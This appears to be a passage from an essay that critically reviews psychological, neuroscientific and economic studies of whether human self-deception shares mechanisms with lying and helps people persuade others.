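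A more serious challenge comes from philosophers who think some self-deceivers do keep track of the truth. Suppose Sam stops phoning Sally's office after six and suggests a film whenever friends propose the theatre. If Sally and Jones started meeting at a restaurant and Sam began to avoid the restaurant instead, he would seem to know what he was avoiding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites controversial research suggesting that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them. Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett use such findings to argue that some people unconsciously pursue the goal of misleading themselves, and keep track of the truth so that they can avoid it. Ryan Doody replies that the evidence does not establish this.

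Doody's caution seems right, because a person could pursue many goals unconsciously without having the goal of misleading himself. Sam may turn away from whatever makes him uneasy, which would explain why he avoids the theatre after his friend's report. That tendency would not explain how he avoided a restaurant that nobody had mentioned and that he had no reason to find unpleasant. If researchers found people who reliably did this, those people would resemble the embezzler who keeps the real figures in his head, and Mele's account would not fit them.

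## Whether lying and self-deception look alike in the brain, the body and personality

If Yudkowsky is right that there is a circuit for lying in general, some brain activity should occur both when people lie and when they deceive themselves, but not when they do something equally difficult or selfish without deceiving anyone. Otherwise the activity might reflect the difficulty or the selfishness. Self-deceivers might also sweat or hesitate as liars do, and people who lie often should tend to deceive themselves often.

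Researchers know much more about lying than about self-deception. An experimenter can get someone to lie in a brain scanner just by asking, but few people can deceive themselves on request.

### Brain scans of liars

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show roughly where the brain is working harder. Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, combined 45 functional MRI studies that compared deceptive with honest behaviour. In 26 of the studies, experimenters told participants when to lie. In others, participants could choose to cheat, and in some they only judged other people's lies. Seven areas tended to be more active during deception: the insula (deep in a fold of the brain) and the supramarginal gyrus (towards the back) on both sides, and three areas of the frontal lobes.

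These areas are also active in many other tasks. Meier and colleagues looked them up in a database of more than 3,400 imaging papers. The left insula often appeared in studies of language, attention and reasoning, and the right insula in studies of attention and pain. The left superior frontal gyrus, one of the three frontal areas, often appeared in studies of attention and working memory. They also describe an earlier meta-analysis that linked 10 of 13 areas associated with lying to working memory, holding back a response or switching between tasks.

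A liar needs all of these abilities, but so does an interpreter, who has to remember a French sentence, avoid repeating it in French and say it in English. If self-deception activated the same areas, we would learn only that it also takes mental control. Even lying may not rely on a single circuit, because Ganis and colleagues (2009) report that spontaneous and rehearsed lies use partly different brain systems.

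Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, found that the control areas' role in lying depends on the person. According to *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on the study, more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus made cheating less likely in people who often cheated and more likely in people who were usually honest. The area seems to help people act against their habits.

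Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tried to separate lying from selfishness. Their 33 participants saw two ways of dividing money, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for another player, or the reverse. The other player chose between the two options without seeing the amounts. In one game, participants told the other player which option would earn that player more, and could lie. In a second game, participants said only which option they preferred, so they could be selfish but had no chance to lie.

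Lee and colleagues trained a computer program on scans from the first game. When given two averaged scans from a new person, it correctly identified the one recorded during lying in 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But when they ran it on the second game, in which nobody lied, it distinguished selfish choices from generous ones in 70% of cases. The two rates did not differ significantly. Much of what the program detected was therefore something other than lying, such as wanting the money or feeling uneasy about taking it.

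They then adjusted the program so that it could no longer detect selfishness in the second game. It could still tell single lies from single truths, but its score was only 56%, where guessing would get 50%. After a similar correction, the superior frontal gyrus still carried some information about lying, while an area at the back of the brain that had seemed useful carried none. So there may be brain activity specific to lying, though it is faint. Lee and colleagues did not look for it in self-deceivers. Running the adjusted program on scans of people deceiving themselves would test Yudkowsky's idea much better than listing overlapping brain areas.

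Deceiving others also involves working out what they are thinking, which self-deception may not require. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, scanned people playing a game against an opponent. Brain areas that support this ability became more active when players meant to deceive, even if the message they sent was true. Mary needed this ability when she misled John with a true remark about Valentino's illness, but Sam doesn't obviously need it to misread the evidence about Sally when he is alone.

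The brain's response to lying can also fade. In 2016, Neil Garrett and three colleagues scanned people's brains while they estimated the money in jars of pennies, under rules that sometimes rewarded false estimates. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* reports that participants became more dishonest over successive rounds when they stood to gain, while the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, responded less to their dishonesty. A larger fall in that response predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next decision, according to the study's abstract, which is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How Lying Takes Our Brains Down a ‘Slippery Slope’*.

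Engelmann and Fehr (2016) point out that the payouts varied at random, so participants had not simply got used to the rewards. Lying therefore probably does get emotionally easier with repetition, as Yudkowsky would expect of a habit. But the result doesn't show that the participants started to believe their estimates, just as a mechanic who no longer feels bad about overcharging may still know the fair price.

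### Brain scans of self-deceivers

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus developed the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire that tries to separate two ways of flattering oneself. *The Serial Effects of Callous‐Unemotional Traits and Gray Matter Density* describes self-deception as giving a favourable description of oneself and believing it, and impression management as deliberately exaggerating one's good behaviour, for example by claiming never to litter.

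In *Neural correlates of self-deception and impression-management*, Farrow, Burgess and colleagues (2015) scanned 20 people as they answered this questionnaire, asking them to make the best possible impression in one condition and a bad impression in another. Faking answers to either the self-deception or the impression-management questions activated the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and an area lower down on the left side of the frontal lobe. Faking the impression-management answers also activated another left frontal area and part of the left temporal lobe. Farrow and colleagues concluded that self-deception and impression management share a network but can be told apart.

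The participants were probably not deceiving themselves, so this is probably not direct evidence that lying and self-deception share some brain mechanisms. Someone who follows an instruction to look good by claiming that his first impressions of people are always right knows that he is faking. The study therefore compared two ways of faking a questionnaire. Faking a good impression, which is closer to everyday self-flattery, produced no brain activity that passed the statistical threshold.

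The same problem affects a suggestion in the paper's last paragraph, which Marginal Revolution's *Do we self-deceive to better fool others?* (2014) quotes. Farrow and colleagues suggest, as an appealing "pop-psychology" interpretation, that being excessively honest with ourselves is what we practise least. They equate this honesty with faking bad on the self-deception questions. But a confident woman who claims to doubt every decision because an experimenter asked her to look bad is telling unflattering lies, not being honest with herself.

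Meier and colleagues counted this study, including its self-deception questions, among their 45 studies of deception. Their map of lying therefore already includes a little of what the study's researchers called self-deception, which affects any comparison of self-deception with that map.

A better method is to create conditions in which people might deceive themselves without being asked to. *Self-deception: Distorted metacognitive process in ambiguous contexts* describes three studies that let people cheat by using answer cues, then examined whether their confidence afterwards was based on their actual ability. Participants deceived themselves when the cues were easy to access, but not when accessing them took effort. The researchers suggest that easy cheating makes it less clear whether a good result came from the cues or from ability. In a scanning study of 33 people, they found activity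 related to self-deception in the front part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

Farrow and colleagues found their overlap roughly in the medial prefrontal cortex, but this region is also active in people who are not deceiving anyone. In *Roles of the MPFC and insula in impression management under social observation*, people who knew that others were watching judged whether words described themselves or a friend. The region responded more strongly to negative words when they judged themselves and to positive words when they judged a friend. Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, report that believing something about oneself uses some of the same areas as believing anything else. We should expect activity in the medial prefrontal cortex whenever people decide what is true of themselves, whether or not they are right.

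### Sweating when unsure

Lying tends to make people sweat slightly, which lets their skin conduct electricity better. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to compare lying and telling the truth with a state in between.

Their 32 volunteers, students in Italy, went through the following steps 20 times:

1. They solved four logic problems and said whether they thought they had done among the best or among the worst.
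2. A screen told them that they were certainly among the best, probably among the best, probably among the worst or certainly among the worst. These messages were random.
3. A woman who posed as an expert in lie detection asked three questions, the last of which was whether they believed they were among the best. They had to answer yes to all three.
4. They rated from 0 to 100 how well they had convinced her.

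The researchers treated a yes after "certainly among the worst" as a lie and a yes after "certainly among the best" as the truth. They combined the two "probably" messages into one uncertain condition because skin responses to them did not differ significantly. The table shows their estimates, with the differences in skin response converted to percentages.

| Comparison | Confidence in having convinced her | Skin response |
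|---|---|---|
| Lying compared with truth | 10.5 points lower | 44% larger |
| Lying compared with being unsure | 6.0 points lower | 24% larger |
| Being unsure compared with truth | 4.5 points lower | 16% larger |

People who were unsure fell between liars and truth-tellers on both measures. Sensors on two facial muscles showed no clear differences.

Romano Cappi and colleagues suggest that the unsure participants may have told a partial lie or deceived themselves. Interviewed by Dolan (2026) for *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception*, two of the researchers favoured self-deception and said that people sometimes "lie to themselves before lying to others".

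But self-deception requires a belief that goes against the evidence, so being unsure does not qualify, and the researchers did not ask participants what they believed after seeing the message. A participant who believes a message saying he is probably among the best is following the evidence. If he reads that he is probably among the worst and still believes he is among the best, he might be deceiving himself. He might instead accept the message privately and say yes only because the rules require it.

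A simpler explanation is that people sweat more the more they doubt what they are saying. For example, a witness who thinks a getaway car was probably blue, but has to answer yes or no, may sweat more than a witness who is certain, even though neither has deceived himself.

Romano Cappi and colleagues also argue that their participants met an older test for self-deception, which requires a person to hold two contradictory beliefs. They count a participant's own high rating as one belief and the uncertain message as the other. But a message on a screen is only evidence, and the participant may never have believed it.

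Even if the unsure participants had deceived themselves, the result would fit poorly with the strategic view, because they should then have looked like truth-tellers. Romano Cappi and colleagues had predicted that unsure people would respond as truth-tellers do. At best, the participants were partly convinced and so gained only part of the benefit of self-deception.

The results are also open to doubt. The researchers analysed only the rounds in which participants had rated themselves among the best, so everyone in the lying condition had just learned that they had badly overrated themselves. Surprise or disappointment could have raised their skin response. The first two questions, which did not concern performance, produced no significant differences. This counts against a general upset, but being asked about the bad news could have brought the feeling back. Usable skin responses came from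 only 21 people in the lying condition, 28 in the uncertain one and 29 in the truthful one, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

### Mental effort

Trivers's theory also implies that self-deception takes less mental effort than lying. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in three experiments with Chinese students.

In the first experiment, a group that Jian and colleagues called the self-deception group took a short general-knowledge test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. They then predicted their score on a second test without answers. Their predictions averaged 103, compared with 75 for a control group that had never seen any answers, so they seem to have given themselves credit for answers they had read off the page. A deception group also saw the answers to the first test, but marked their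 own second test, knowing that nobody would check.

All the groups then rated how demanding the session had been. The average rating was 62.0 in the deception group, 33.8 in the self-deception group and 28.6 in the control group.

The large gap between deception and self-deception fits Trivers's theory, but the groups had done different things. Marking a test and adding up the score is extra work, even when done honestly. The deception group also only had the chance to lie, and the published results do not show how many did. In a fair comparison, every group would have marked its own test.

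In the second experiment, 100 students memorised 60 words and learned that they would later have to hide half of them from either a teacher or a fellow student. Jian and colleagues expected that deceiving a teacher would lead to more self-deception, because a teacher is harder to fool and more dangerous to offend. When asked to write down the first word that came to mind, students preparing to deceive a teacher produced an average of 5.4 of the words they had to hide, compared with 7.4 for those preparing to deceive a fellow student. Once they no longer had to deceive anyone, more of these words came back.

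This is an ingenious way to look for Trivers's hidden truths, which should return to consciousness when they are no longer dangerous. But a student who briefly can't think of a word has not acquired a false belief. The effort ratings are also confusing. Students preparing to deceive a teacher rated the task as less demanding (33.8) than the others did (57.5). Yet Jian and colleagues write in their results that deceiving someone of high status is more demanding, then write the opposite in their discussion.

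The third experiment is more informative about how self-deception works. Jian and colleagues had 120 students take the two tests while remembering either a difficult or an easy set of 12 numbers. Among those who had seen answers on the first test, students with the difficult numbers overestimated their second score by 47 points, and those with the easy numbers by 31. This result fits Mele's account better than the view that self-deception is a plan that takes effort to carry out. If it were, the difficult numbers should have reduced it. Flattering predictions may come easily, and a person may need spare attention to remember that the answers were at the bottom of the page.

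The effort that self-deception saves may also be smaller than Trivers thought. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, had 75 people make true and false statements about their opinions. They took 5.5 seconds to start a lie and 4.1 seconds to start a true statement, and reported more effort, guilt and anxiety when lying. But they had to follow instructions on a tablet computer about when to lie. In *The motor cost of telling lies*, participants decided freely whether to deceive someone, and the data did not support the usual view that lying is more demanding than telling the truth. This may be because people who choose their own lies mostly tell easy ones.

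### Whether the same people do both

Wright and colleagues also measured personality. Their participants sat in groups of five, and each made eight true and eight false statements on topics such as nuclear power and animal testing. The other four judged whether each statement was true. The best liars and the best judges could win £50. Beforehand, everyone had completed the self-deception part of Paulhus's questionnaire, rated how acceptable they considered lying, and taken tests of three personality traits often associated with deceit.

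The shared-process view predicts that people who are comfortable with lying will also score high on self-deception, while the trade-off view predicts that they will score low. Wright and colleagues found a correlation of −0.09 among 75 people, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. With a sample that size, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.31 and 0.14. This range counts against a strong positive relationship but is consistent with a moderate trade-off.

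Machiavellianism, a manipulative and cynical attitude to other people, may be a better guide to how much people lie than their approval of lying is, because Machiavellian people reported telling more lies in a diary study that Wright and colleagues cite. The correlation between Machiavellianism and self-deception was 0.12, which slightly favours the shared-process view but is too small to distinguish from chance in a group this size.

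Listeners found people who scored higher on self-deception less credible (a correlation of 0.26), whether they were lying or telling the truth, but did not find their lies significantly easier to detect. People who scored higher were also less confident that their lies would be believed. These findings are a problem for von Hippel and Trivers's suggestion that self-deceivers benefit from seeming sure of themselves.

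The finding is weaker evidence about whether believing a falsehood helps someone pass it on, since the participants knew which of their statements were false. It may also be due to chance. Wright and colleagues compared five traits with four measures of performance, and two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant. We would expect about one even if none of the traits mattered.

Wright and colleagues found that people whose lies were hard to detect were better at detecting other people's lies, with a correlation of 0.47, which replicated their earlier result. This is the opposite of what we might expect if lying and self-deception shared a process and lying weakened people's grip on what is true. They think practice may explain skill at lying, and suggest that good liars control how long they hesitate, which listeners use as a clue. Yudkowsky's advice to learn lie detection from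 a con man fits this result. But most people in the study were poor judges, with overall accuracy of 51%, and someone who notices a stranger's hesitation may still overlook his own wishful thinking.

The largest weakness in this evidence is the self-deception questionnaire. A man who says his first impressions are usually right gets a higher score, but nobody checks whether they are. If he is a good judge of people, the questionnaire counts accurate self-knowledge as self-deception. Similarly, a woman who truthfully says she never litters gets a higher score for impression management. The questionnaire also measures a general tendency, so it would miss someone who is modest about most things but deceives himself about his marriage.

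The questionnaire also cannot distinguish sincere boasts from insincere ones. Farrow and colleagues found that instructions to fake changed self-deception scores less than impression-management scores, which suggests that Paulhus's distinction between the two is at least partly real. But a determined liar could still claim great self-confidence without feeling any. If people who score high on one part also score high on the other, the reason might simply be that some people like to give flattering answers.

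A better study would compare lying and self-deception without asking people to describe either. Participants could privately roll a die 30 times and receive more money for reporting higher numbers. Those who lied a lot would report improbably high totals. They would also take a test and estimate their score, and be paid for accuracy so that boasting would lose them money. If the participants who inflated their die rolls most also overestimated their scores most, the shared-process view would have much better support than it gets from any of these questionnaires.

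## Whether people deceive themselves in order to persuade, and whether it works

Suppose the man with the faulty gearbox has a buyer coming on Saturday. The strategic view predicts that by Friday he will think more highly of the gearbox than he would if he were keeping the car, and that this will help him sell it. Either prediction could be true without the other. He might come to trust the gearbox but gain nothing, because buyers can't tell sincere sellers from liars. Or sincere sellers might do better, even if expecting a buyer makes nobody sincere.

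Researchers have tested both claims, often with people's opinions of their own test scores, since a score is easy to check.

### Confidence before an interview

For *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave 288 students in Munich ten minutes to solve puzzles from an intelligence test. A computer compared each student's score with those of three others. Half the students then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about interviews at this point. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group of four.

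Contestants put their probability of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the other students put theirs at 57.8%. Two students in every four were in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. Both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of an interview seems to have made the contestants more so.

A contestant might give a high number without believing it, perhaps because he is already in the mood to boast. To discourage this, Schwardmann and van der Weele paid for accuracy. Each student named the probability at which he would be equally happy to play a lottery with that chance of winning €3 or to receive €3 if he had been in the top two. The computer then picked a lottery at random. If its odds were better than the number he had named, he played it. Otherwise he won the €3 only if he had been in the top two.

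Suppose a student really thinks his chances are 60%. If he says 80% and the computer picks a 70% lottery, he has to rely on his test result, which he thinks is the worse bet. If he says 40% and the computer picks a 50% lottery, he has to play the lottery when he would rather rely on the test. So he does best by saying 60%. Economists call a belief reported under such rules an incentivised belief. A blog post about the study, *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), describes the method more simply as letting people bet on their own performance.

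Under this method, students earn the most on average by reporting their real beliefs, but exaggerating costs them little. If all lotteries are equally likely, a student who adds 4 points to his real belief loses about a quarter of a cent on average, and one who adds 30 points loses about 14 cents. The students' privacy probably mattered as much as the money. They had nobody to impress, because Schwardmann and van der Weele told them that no other participant would see their estimates.

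The result was fragile at first. If the prospect of an interview had no effect, a gap of at least 4.2 points would appear by chance about one time in twenty (p = 0.049). The gap is not statistically significant at the usual threshold without one student, who had not heard about the interviews and put his chances at only 5%. He had missed the top two, so there was no good reason to exclude him, but a finding shouldn't depend on one person. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore repeated the experiment with 400 students. This time contestants averaged 60.8% and the others 54.4%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred.

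The repeat experiment also tested other reasons why contestants might inflate their beliefs. It found no evidence that they did so to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy anticipating a good result, or to seem consistent to the experimenters. The result about guilt counts slightly against the trade-off view, which predicts that people who hate lying will distort their beliefs the most.

This is good evidence that having someone to persuade can distort private belief, because participants all took the same test and were randomly assigned to expect an interview or not.

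### Looking for good news

A contestant in Munich could rely only on his own impression of the test. In ordinary life, people can look for information and choose where to look.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave 600 Americans an online test of 30 general-knowledge questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince other people that they had done well, before estimating their own score. The other half estimated their score first, then wrote the essay. Soldà and colleagues paid for persuasive essays and for accurate estimates, and participants didn't know about the second of these two tasks while doing the first.

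People who wrote the essay first believed, on average, that they had answered 23.2 questions correctly, compared with 22.5 for those who made the estimate first, though the two groups had done about equally well. Both averages were slightly too low, so the essay-first group's was more accurate. But that group was less accurate about its rank, overestimating the share of other participants they had beaten by 23 percentage points, compared with 19 for the other group.

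Some participants could check their answers to ten questions of their choice before starting on either task. Those about to write an essay had got 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their score. In this online experiment, the gap arose because people who wanted an accurate estimate checked the questions they had found hard. The essay writers' choices were representative of their whole test, so the gap does not show that they were looking for good news. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in an Australian laboratory, the essay writers favoured questions they had got right, by about 12 percentage points.

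So the need to persuade can make people neglect bad news as well as seek out good news. The man with the gearbox can deceive himself just by skipping the visit to the mechanic that he would have made if he were keeping the car.

Soldà and colleagues also expected people to inflate their beliefs more when they could choose their own feedback, but they found no clear evidence of this. Their design has another weakness as a test of whether people deceive themselves in anticipation of persuading others. The essay writers reported their beliefs after praising themselves in writing, which can itself change what a person believes. The Munich contestants, by contrast, gave their estimates before saying anything to an employer.

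In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) found a similar bias when people judged someone else. According to Scientific American, 306 people watched short videos about a fictional man called Mark and then wrote a persuasive text about him. The researchers offered some a bonus for making Mark seem likable and others a bonus for making him seem unlikable. Some viewers first saw Mark return a wallet and recycle, and later saw him punch a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

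Viewers could stop between videos. Among those paid to make Mark likable, viewers who saw his good behaviour first stopped sooner and ended up with a better opinion of him than those who saw his bad behaviour first. They didn't have to hide a truth from themselves, because they stopped before they learned it. This fits the version of the strategic view in which self-deceivers bias their search for information, and it doesn't require the divided mind that Pinker thought the theory needed.

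### Arguing for a side chosen at random

A twenty-minute laboratory test might catch people off guard in a way that real life would not. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports a more demanding test, with experienced debaters at four international competitions. The debaters were used to arguing for positions they didn't hold, and the organisers decided at random who would argue for and against each motion.

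A pair of debaters might be assigned to support the motion that "this house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement", with 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, they estimated the probability that factual statements were true, such as a claim about how many British people saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free area. Each statement favored one side. They also estimated the probability that their side of the motion would win most of the other debates held at the same time. The researchers paid them for accuracy on both kinds of estimate.

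Before anyone knew the motions, the two sides held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion gave facts that favored it a probability about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. By comparison, left-wing and right-wing debaters differed by less than 5 points on the facts. Debaters arguing for a motion also rated its chances in other rooms about 6 points higher, although their own skill couldn't affect those debates. Before the debate, Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the debaters to divide money between charities, one of them connected with the motion, and found no clear difference between the sides.

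The debaters' views did not converge after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. They could name more opposing arguments afterwards, but the two sides still differed by 5 points on the facts and 8 points in confidence. When some of them answered the factual questions again on the second day of the competition, about four fifths of the factual gap remained.

At the two online competitions, the researchers also set the prize for accuracy at either €5 or €50. The larger prize did not reduce the gap on the facts. The gap in confidence was 9 points with the €5 prize and about 5 with the €50 prize, a difference that may be due to chance. This evidence makes simple boasting a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that people will hold on to a convenient belief however much money they lose by it.

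Debaters with more years of practice showed less than half as large a gap on the facts as other debaters, but the same gap in confidence. The judges, who were also experienced debaters, predicted both gaps fairly well. So people can have this bias even when they know about it and can estimate its size.

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the same data with different statistical methods. When they adjusted for what debaters believed at the start of the competition, the gap on the facts fell only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. The result therefore probably does not depend on one choice of method, though only new debates could show whether it would happen again.

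Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters arguing for a motion moved 9.3 points towards it, while those arguing against it did not move away from it at all. They compared the debaters with the judges, who answered the same questions without having to argue, and concluded that both sides had persuaded themselves about equally. The difference may be due to the questions rather than to its being easier to talk oneself into a proposal than out of one. Each debater answered different questions before the debate than at the start, and the new statements may have seemed more plausible when they favoured the motion. If this moved everyone about 5 points towards the motion, and self-persuasion moved each side about 4 points towards its own position, the result would be the same.

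The debates fit Mercier's theory at least as well as they fit Trivers's. A debater who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side will find mostly arguments for that side, and he may forget to allow for this when he judges the facts. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the surplus of arguments for a debater's own side explained part of the shift in belief. On Mercier's account, the new belief is a side effect of preparing well and need not help the debater win. To tell the theories apart, we have to know whether believing something makes a person more persuasive.

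### Whether confidence convinces

Both experiments with written essays seem to show that self-deception helps people persuade. In one, people who had formed a better opinion of Mark wrote more convincing texts about his good nature. In the other, by Soldà and colleagues, five readers judged each essay and guessed slightly higher scores for people who had written the essay before estimating their own score. Soldà and colleagues calculated that, among participants who could choose which answers to check, each extra answer a participant believed was correct raised the readers' guess by about 0.6 questions.

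This calculation assumes that the order of the tasks influenced readers only by changing what the writers believed. Soldà and colleagues call the assumption restrictive, and it may well be false. A writer who has just seen that eight of his ten chosen answers were right can say so in his essay, and one who has watched Mark return a wallet can describe it. Such details would help a writer persuade readers even if he privately doubted his own case.

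A fair test has to change what people believe without giving them anything new to say. Schwardmann and van der Weele managed this with coloured balls. Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a ball from one of two virtual urns:

- For contestants who had been in the top two, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones.
- For contestants who had not, it held 5 black balls and 15 red ones.

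A black ball was therefore good news, but one contestant in four could expect to see the wrong colour. Two contestants with equally good scores might see different balls by luck, and the one with the black ball would be more confident. Because this difference in confidence came from chance, it could be used to measure the effect of confidence itself. A simple comparison of confident and unconfident people couldn't do this, because confident people may also be more attractive or more talkative.

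In the interviews, contestants could convey little besides their confidence. Each said one sentence giving the probability that he had been in the top two, and he could name any number. The employer then had a few seconds to study his face and posture. Employers were the students who had not known about the interviews earlier, and they could win money by judging accurately who had done well.

On a scale from 0 to 100, employers rated contestants who had seen a black ball almost 6 points higher than equally successful contestants who had seen a red one. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimated that each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's rating by 0.32 points, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.57.

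Some of this effect came from what the contestants said, since employers gave better ratings to people who named higher numbers. But confidence seemed to help even among contestants who named the same number. If two contestants both claimed an 80% chance, but one privately believed 70% and the other 50%, the study's estimates imply that the employer would rate the more sincere one about 6 points higher. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing a believer with a liar. The comparison is imperfect because contestants chose their own numbers, and a person who adds 30 points to his real belief may differ in other ways from a person who adds 10.

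A contestant in this experiment who became more hopeful after seeing a black ball wasn't deceiving himself, because he was responding to evidence that was right three times in four. The result supports the strategic view only if confidence that comes from wishful thinking persuades an audience equally well. That seems likely, since the employer sees only the contestant's face and not the reasons for his confidence, but the experiment doesn't test it.

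### The employers who learned to spot lies

If self-deception works by removing the signs of lying, it should be most useful against people who know those signs. In a third of the sessions, the employers therefore took a three-minute tutorial based on tips from wikiHow. They were taught to watch for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and facial expressions that didn't match the words.

The random draw went wrong in these sessions, and very few contestants saw a ball of the misleading colour. Those who felt confident were therefore nearly always those who had done well, so the data can't show whether employers were responding to confidence or to real ability.

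At face value, the trained employers ignored confidence and recognised the contestants who had performed well. This would count against the strategic view, but it would also be very strange. Knowing that liars fidget might help an employer notice that a contestant is exaggerating, but it shouldn't help him tell which of two sincere contestants is better at puzzles. Schwardmann and van der Weele said they reported these results only for full disclosure, and it would be a mistake to draw a conclusion from them in either direction.

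### Overrating oneself among classmates

People usually get to know each other through more than a one-sentence interview. In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) studied 73 first-year students at two London universities who met weekly in small discussion groups. Almost none of them had known each other before university. After the first meeting, each student privately predicted the grade and rank that they and every other participant in their group would get on the next assignment. Students earned £1 for each prediction that was exactly right.

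Students who overrated themselves tended to be overrated by their classmates. Lamba and Nityananda measured a correlation of 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, after allowing for how well each student actually did. Classmates did not seem to see through the unjustified confidence with time, since six weeks later the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, if anything a little higher.

The persistence is interesting because critics of laboratory studies say that real audiences are people who know us. Still, the correlation has a simpler explanation than self-deception. A student might speak well in discussions but write poor essays. She and her classmates have all heard her speak, but none of them has seen her essays, so they all wrongly predict a high grade. She hasn't deceived herself, because her evidence supported the prediction, and she has misled her classmates only by speaking well.

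The data give some support to this reading. In the first week, students' predictions of their own grades were almost unrelated to the grades they received, and so were their classmates' predictions. Nobody seems to have known enough to predict a grade. We could call an overoptimistic student self-deceived only if we knew that she had ignored signs of a worse result, and students three weeks into university had seen few such signs.

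Students who underrated themselves were also underrated by others, which is a problem for the strategic view. Lamba and Nityananda suggest that looking weak can sometimes be useful, for instance to avoid a conflict or get out of work. That may be true, but it's hard to see what a student would gain from looking weak in a discussion group.

### How well people tell truth from lies

The experiment with the coloured balls shows that confidence can convince an audience, but it doesn't show that liars are easy to catch, which is the idea the strategic view began with.

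Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, compared how believable people expect truths and lies to be with how believable they actually are. They first described everyday situations to 1,011 Americans. In one, a car seller tells a buyer that no dog has ever travelled in the car. About 46% thought the buyer would believe the seller if this was true, but only 27% thought so if it was a lie, even though the seller's words were the same. People expected a similar advantage for the truth when a guest praised a friend's cooking or writing.

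One hundred students in California each recorded two half-minute videos. For one, they saw a headline and picture from the *New York Times* and described the event. For the other, they saw a blank screen and could either say so or make up a news story. The great majority made one up. Students could earn $10 for each video that convinced a viewer, and afterwards they estimated how many viewers would believe them. Online, 193 people watched samples of the videos and were paid for correctly guessing whether the students were telling the truth.

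| Type of video | Share of viewers the speakers expected to believe it | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| True | 67% | 56% |
| False | 51% | 52% |

Viewers were barely better than chance at telling lies from truth, as in earlier research on lie detection. On average, the speakers correctly predicted how often viewers would believe their lies, although those who expected to lie well did no better than those who expected to lie badly. But they overestimated the advantage of telling the truth. They expected it to persuade 16 more viewers in every hundred than lying would, and it persuaded only 4 more.

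This suggests a rough limit on how much self-deception could help a speaker persuade such an audience. If he came to believe his invented story completely, and so looked and sounded like a person telling the truth, he should convince 56% of viewers instead of 52%. Even 56% may be too high, because the truthful speakers also had a real event to describe.

The employers in Munich did respond to contestants' private confidence, but this need not contradict the viewers' results, because responding to confidence is different from catching lies. All the speakers in the videos wanted to seem certain, whereas a contestant in Munich might sincerely doubt himself and name a modest number or sound hesitant. If this is right, self-deceivers benefit mainly because they seem sure of themselves, not because they hide the signs of a lie.

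### Whether a mistaken expectation could be enough

Perhaps people deceive themselves because they overestimate how much more convincing sincerity is than lying. A mind that adjusts its beliefs to suit an audience relies on an estimate of what the audience will notice, which may be wrong. The man with the gearbox might talk himself into trusting it because he thinks the buyer would see through a lie, even though the buyer wouldn't have noticed.

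Gneezy and Serra-Garcia did find that such expectations affect what people do. They let another 276 students choose between recording a true video and a false one, under different rules of payment:

| Payment for a true video | Payment for a false video | Paid only if a viewer believes it? | Share who chose the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | Yes | 94% |
| $10 | $20 | Yes | 67% |
| $10 | $10 | No | 90% |
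| $10 | $20 | No | 18% |

Most students lied when a lie paid double and nobody had to believe it, but most told the truth when they also had to convince a viewer. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people often tell the truth because they think it is more persuasive.

This can't be the whole explanation. By the earlier speakers' own expectations, a false video worth $20 would have earned $10.20 on average (51% of $20) and a true one $6.70, so a student who cared only about average earnings should still have lied. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia show that their results make sense if students also dislike risk and feel somewhat bad about lying. Having to persuade someone reduces the expected gain from lying from $10 to $3.50, which a moderate dislike of lying can outweigh.

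The students who expected sincerity to be more convincing responded by being honest, with no obvious need to deceive themselves. But they could choose a true story that was just as useful as a false one. A contestant who has done badly on an intelligence test can't do that. If he thinks that only sincere people are convincing, he can give up the €15, lie and hope to be believed, or come to think that he did well. The experiment doesn't show how many people would deceive themselves in this way, although the Munich contestants' inflated estimates suggest that some do.

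A mistaken expectation also can't explain why self-deception evolved. Natural selection would have favoured self-deceivers only if they actually persuaded more people, whatever they expected. So a defender of the strategic view has to argue that the expectation was once correct and that these experiments use the wrong audience.

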